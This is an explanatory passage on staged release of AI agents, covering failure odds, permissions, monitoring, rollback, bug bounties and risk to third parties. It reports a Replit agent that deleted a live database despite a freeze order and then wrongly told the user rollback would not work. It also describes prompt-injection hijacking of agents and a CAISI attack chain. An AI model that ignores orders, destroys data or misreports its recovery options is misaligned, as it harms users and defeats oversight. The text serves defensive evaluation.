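Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, and the first group has 1,000 users who each give it 20 tasks. The developer can expect two failures in those 20,000 tasks, and has an 86% chance of at least one. If it released the agent to a million such users at once, it could expect 2,000 failures. But the developer can learn from a failure only if somebody notices it. If users report one failure in ten, the developer's chance of hearing about any from the first group falls to 18%.

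Small groups are much worse at finding bad combinations of plugins. Rehberger counted 445 plugins, which form 98,790 possible pairs. With up to three plugins per session, 1,000 sessions could cover at most 3,000 pairs, or about 3%. A small group also attracts few criminals, who have more to gain by waiting until the product has millions of users. A first month with few reported failures is therefore decent evidence about common accidents but weak evidence about attacks.

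#### Limited permissions and monitoring

A developer can reduce the harm from early failures by granting fewer permissions at first. An email agent might start by writing drafts that the user has to send. A draft with the wrong recipient does no damage. Before letting the agent send messages itself, the developer can measure how often users correct its drafts.

Monitoring has to cover the tools as well as the agent. Antipov (2026) wrote in a Russian news report, *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?*, that a third of the connectors for Claude and ChatGPT had changed their permissions within six weeks, without warning to users. At that pace, pre-release test results can be out of date within months. Developers can compare each tool's current definition with the version they tested and repeat the relevant tests when it changes.

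In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident, three days passed before monitoring revealed the agents' activity. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too fast for a person watching a screen to stop it, so monitoring has to be combined with automatic blocks or delays on actions that are hard to reverse.

#### Rollback

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the software or the data. In 2023, OpenAI let developers keep using a fixed version of GPT-4, because a new version could be better on most measures but worse at some tasks. Developers whose agent started choosing the wrong tool after an update could switch back while they looked for the cause. Applications that used only the general name "gpt-4" moved to the new version automatically.

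In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a user, Jason Lemkin, who had ordered a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's fixes included separating test databases from live ones, improving the rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. A developer can test whether an agent obeys a freeze by ordering one and then giving the agent a problem it could solve by changing the database. Asking the agent to undo some damage then tests whether the restore mechanism works and whether the agent knows it exists.

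Some actions have no rollback. Railway could restore a database, but nobody can make an attacker forget an email.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws, so a company can keep looking for attacks after its own testers have finished. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty that covers agents and MCP. It accepts reports of attacks in which outside text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive data or do something harmful, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time.

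The threshold means reviewers don't have to chase results they can't reproduce, but it excludes attacks that would be useful to criminals. If an attack works 10% of the time and a criminal sends it to 1,000 people, it succeeds against about 100 of them. The chain that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, built against ChatGPT agent worked about half the time, so even that attack would have been borderline. Chance also affects which attacks near the threshold qualify. An attack with a true success rate of 40% will succeed in at least five of ten attempts about 37% of the time.

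The programme also excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, although OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular kinds. It doesn't pay for ways around content rules unless the report shows an effect on safety or abuse. Other harmful actions by agents can qualify if the harm is plausible and material, so an accidental deletion might qualify. Anyone testing MCP tools has to follow the terms of each tool's operator, which could rule out some of the combinations that most need testing.

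Companies may also refuse to pay for problems they already know about. In November 2025, Willison noted that Google listed data leaks and code execution through prompt injection as known issues in Antigravity, its coding program, so reports of them were ineligible for rewards. Google had little reason to pay for the same report twice, but the rule removed the reward for finding a worse version of a known attack.

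### Who bears the risk

Gradual release can expose failures that no earlier test could reasonably have found. Users make requests that nobody at the company thought of, and they connect tools that didn't exist when testing ended, as WebPilot's users did. Simulations and replayed conversations can't fully replace gradual release, and a developer that waited until it had tried every combination of requests and tools would never release the product.

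The objection is that the developer learns from the failure while someone else is harmed by it. The Stack quotes Lemkin asking how anyone could use Replit in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Lemkin had at least chosen to use the agent. A warning to the user does not protect people who made no such choice, such as the car rental companies that relied on PocketOS or a person whose private message ends up in someone else's mailbox.

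Users also need enough information to decide whether to take the risk. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. Willison (2025) complained in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that the launch post contained little about prompt injection and mostly referred readers to the system card for an earlier product. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, published a longer explanation only after the launch.

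The objection is strongest where a quick test was available or the harm is permanent. OpenAI could have checked Chat with Code against its own rule in minutes instead of learning about the problem from a user's GitHub account. Relying on early users is easier to justify when the problem is an undocumented interaction between two new tools, as long as those users know they are testing the product and the developer can undo any damage.
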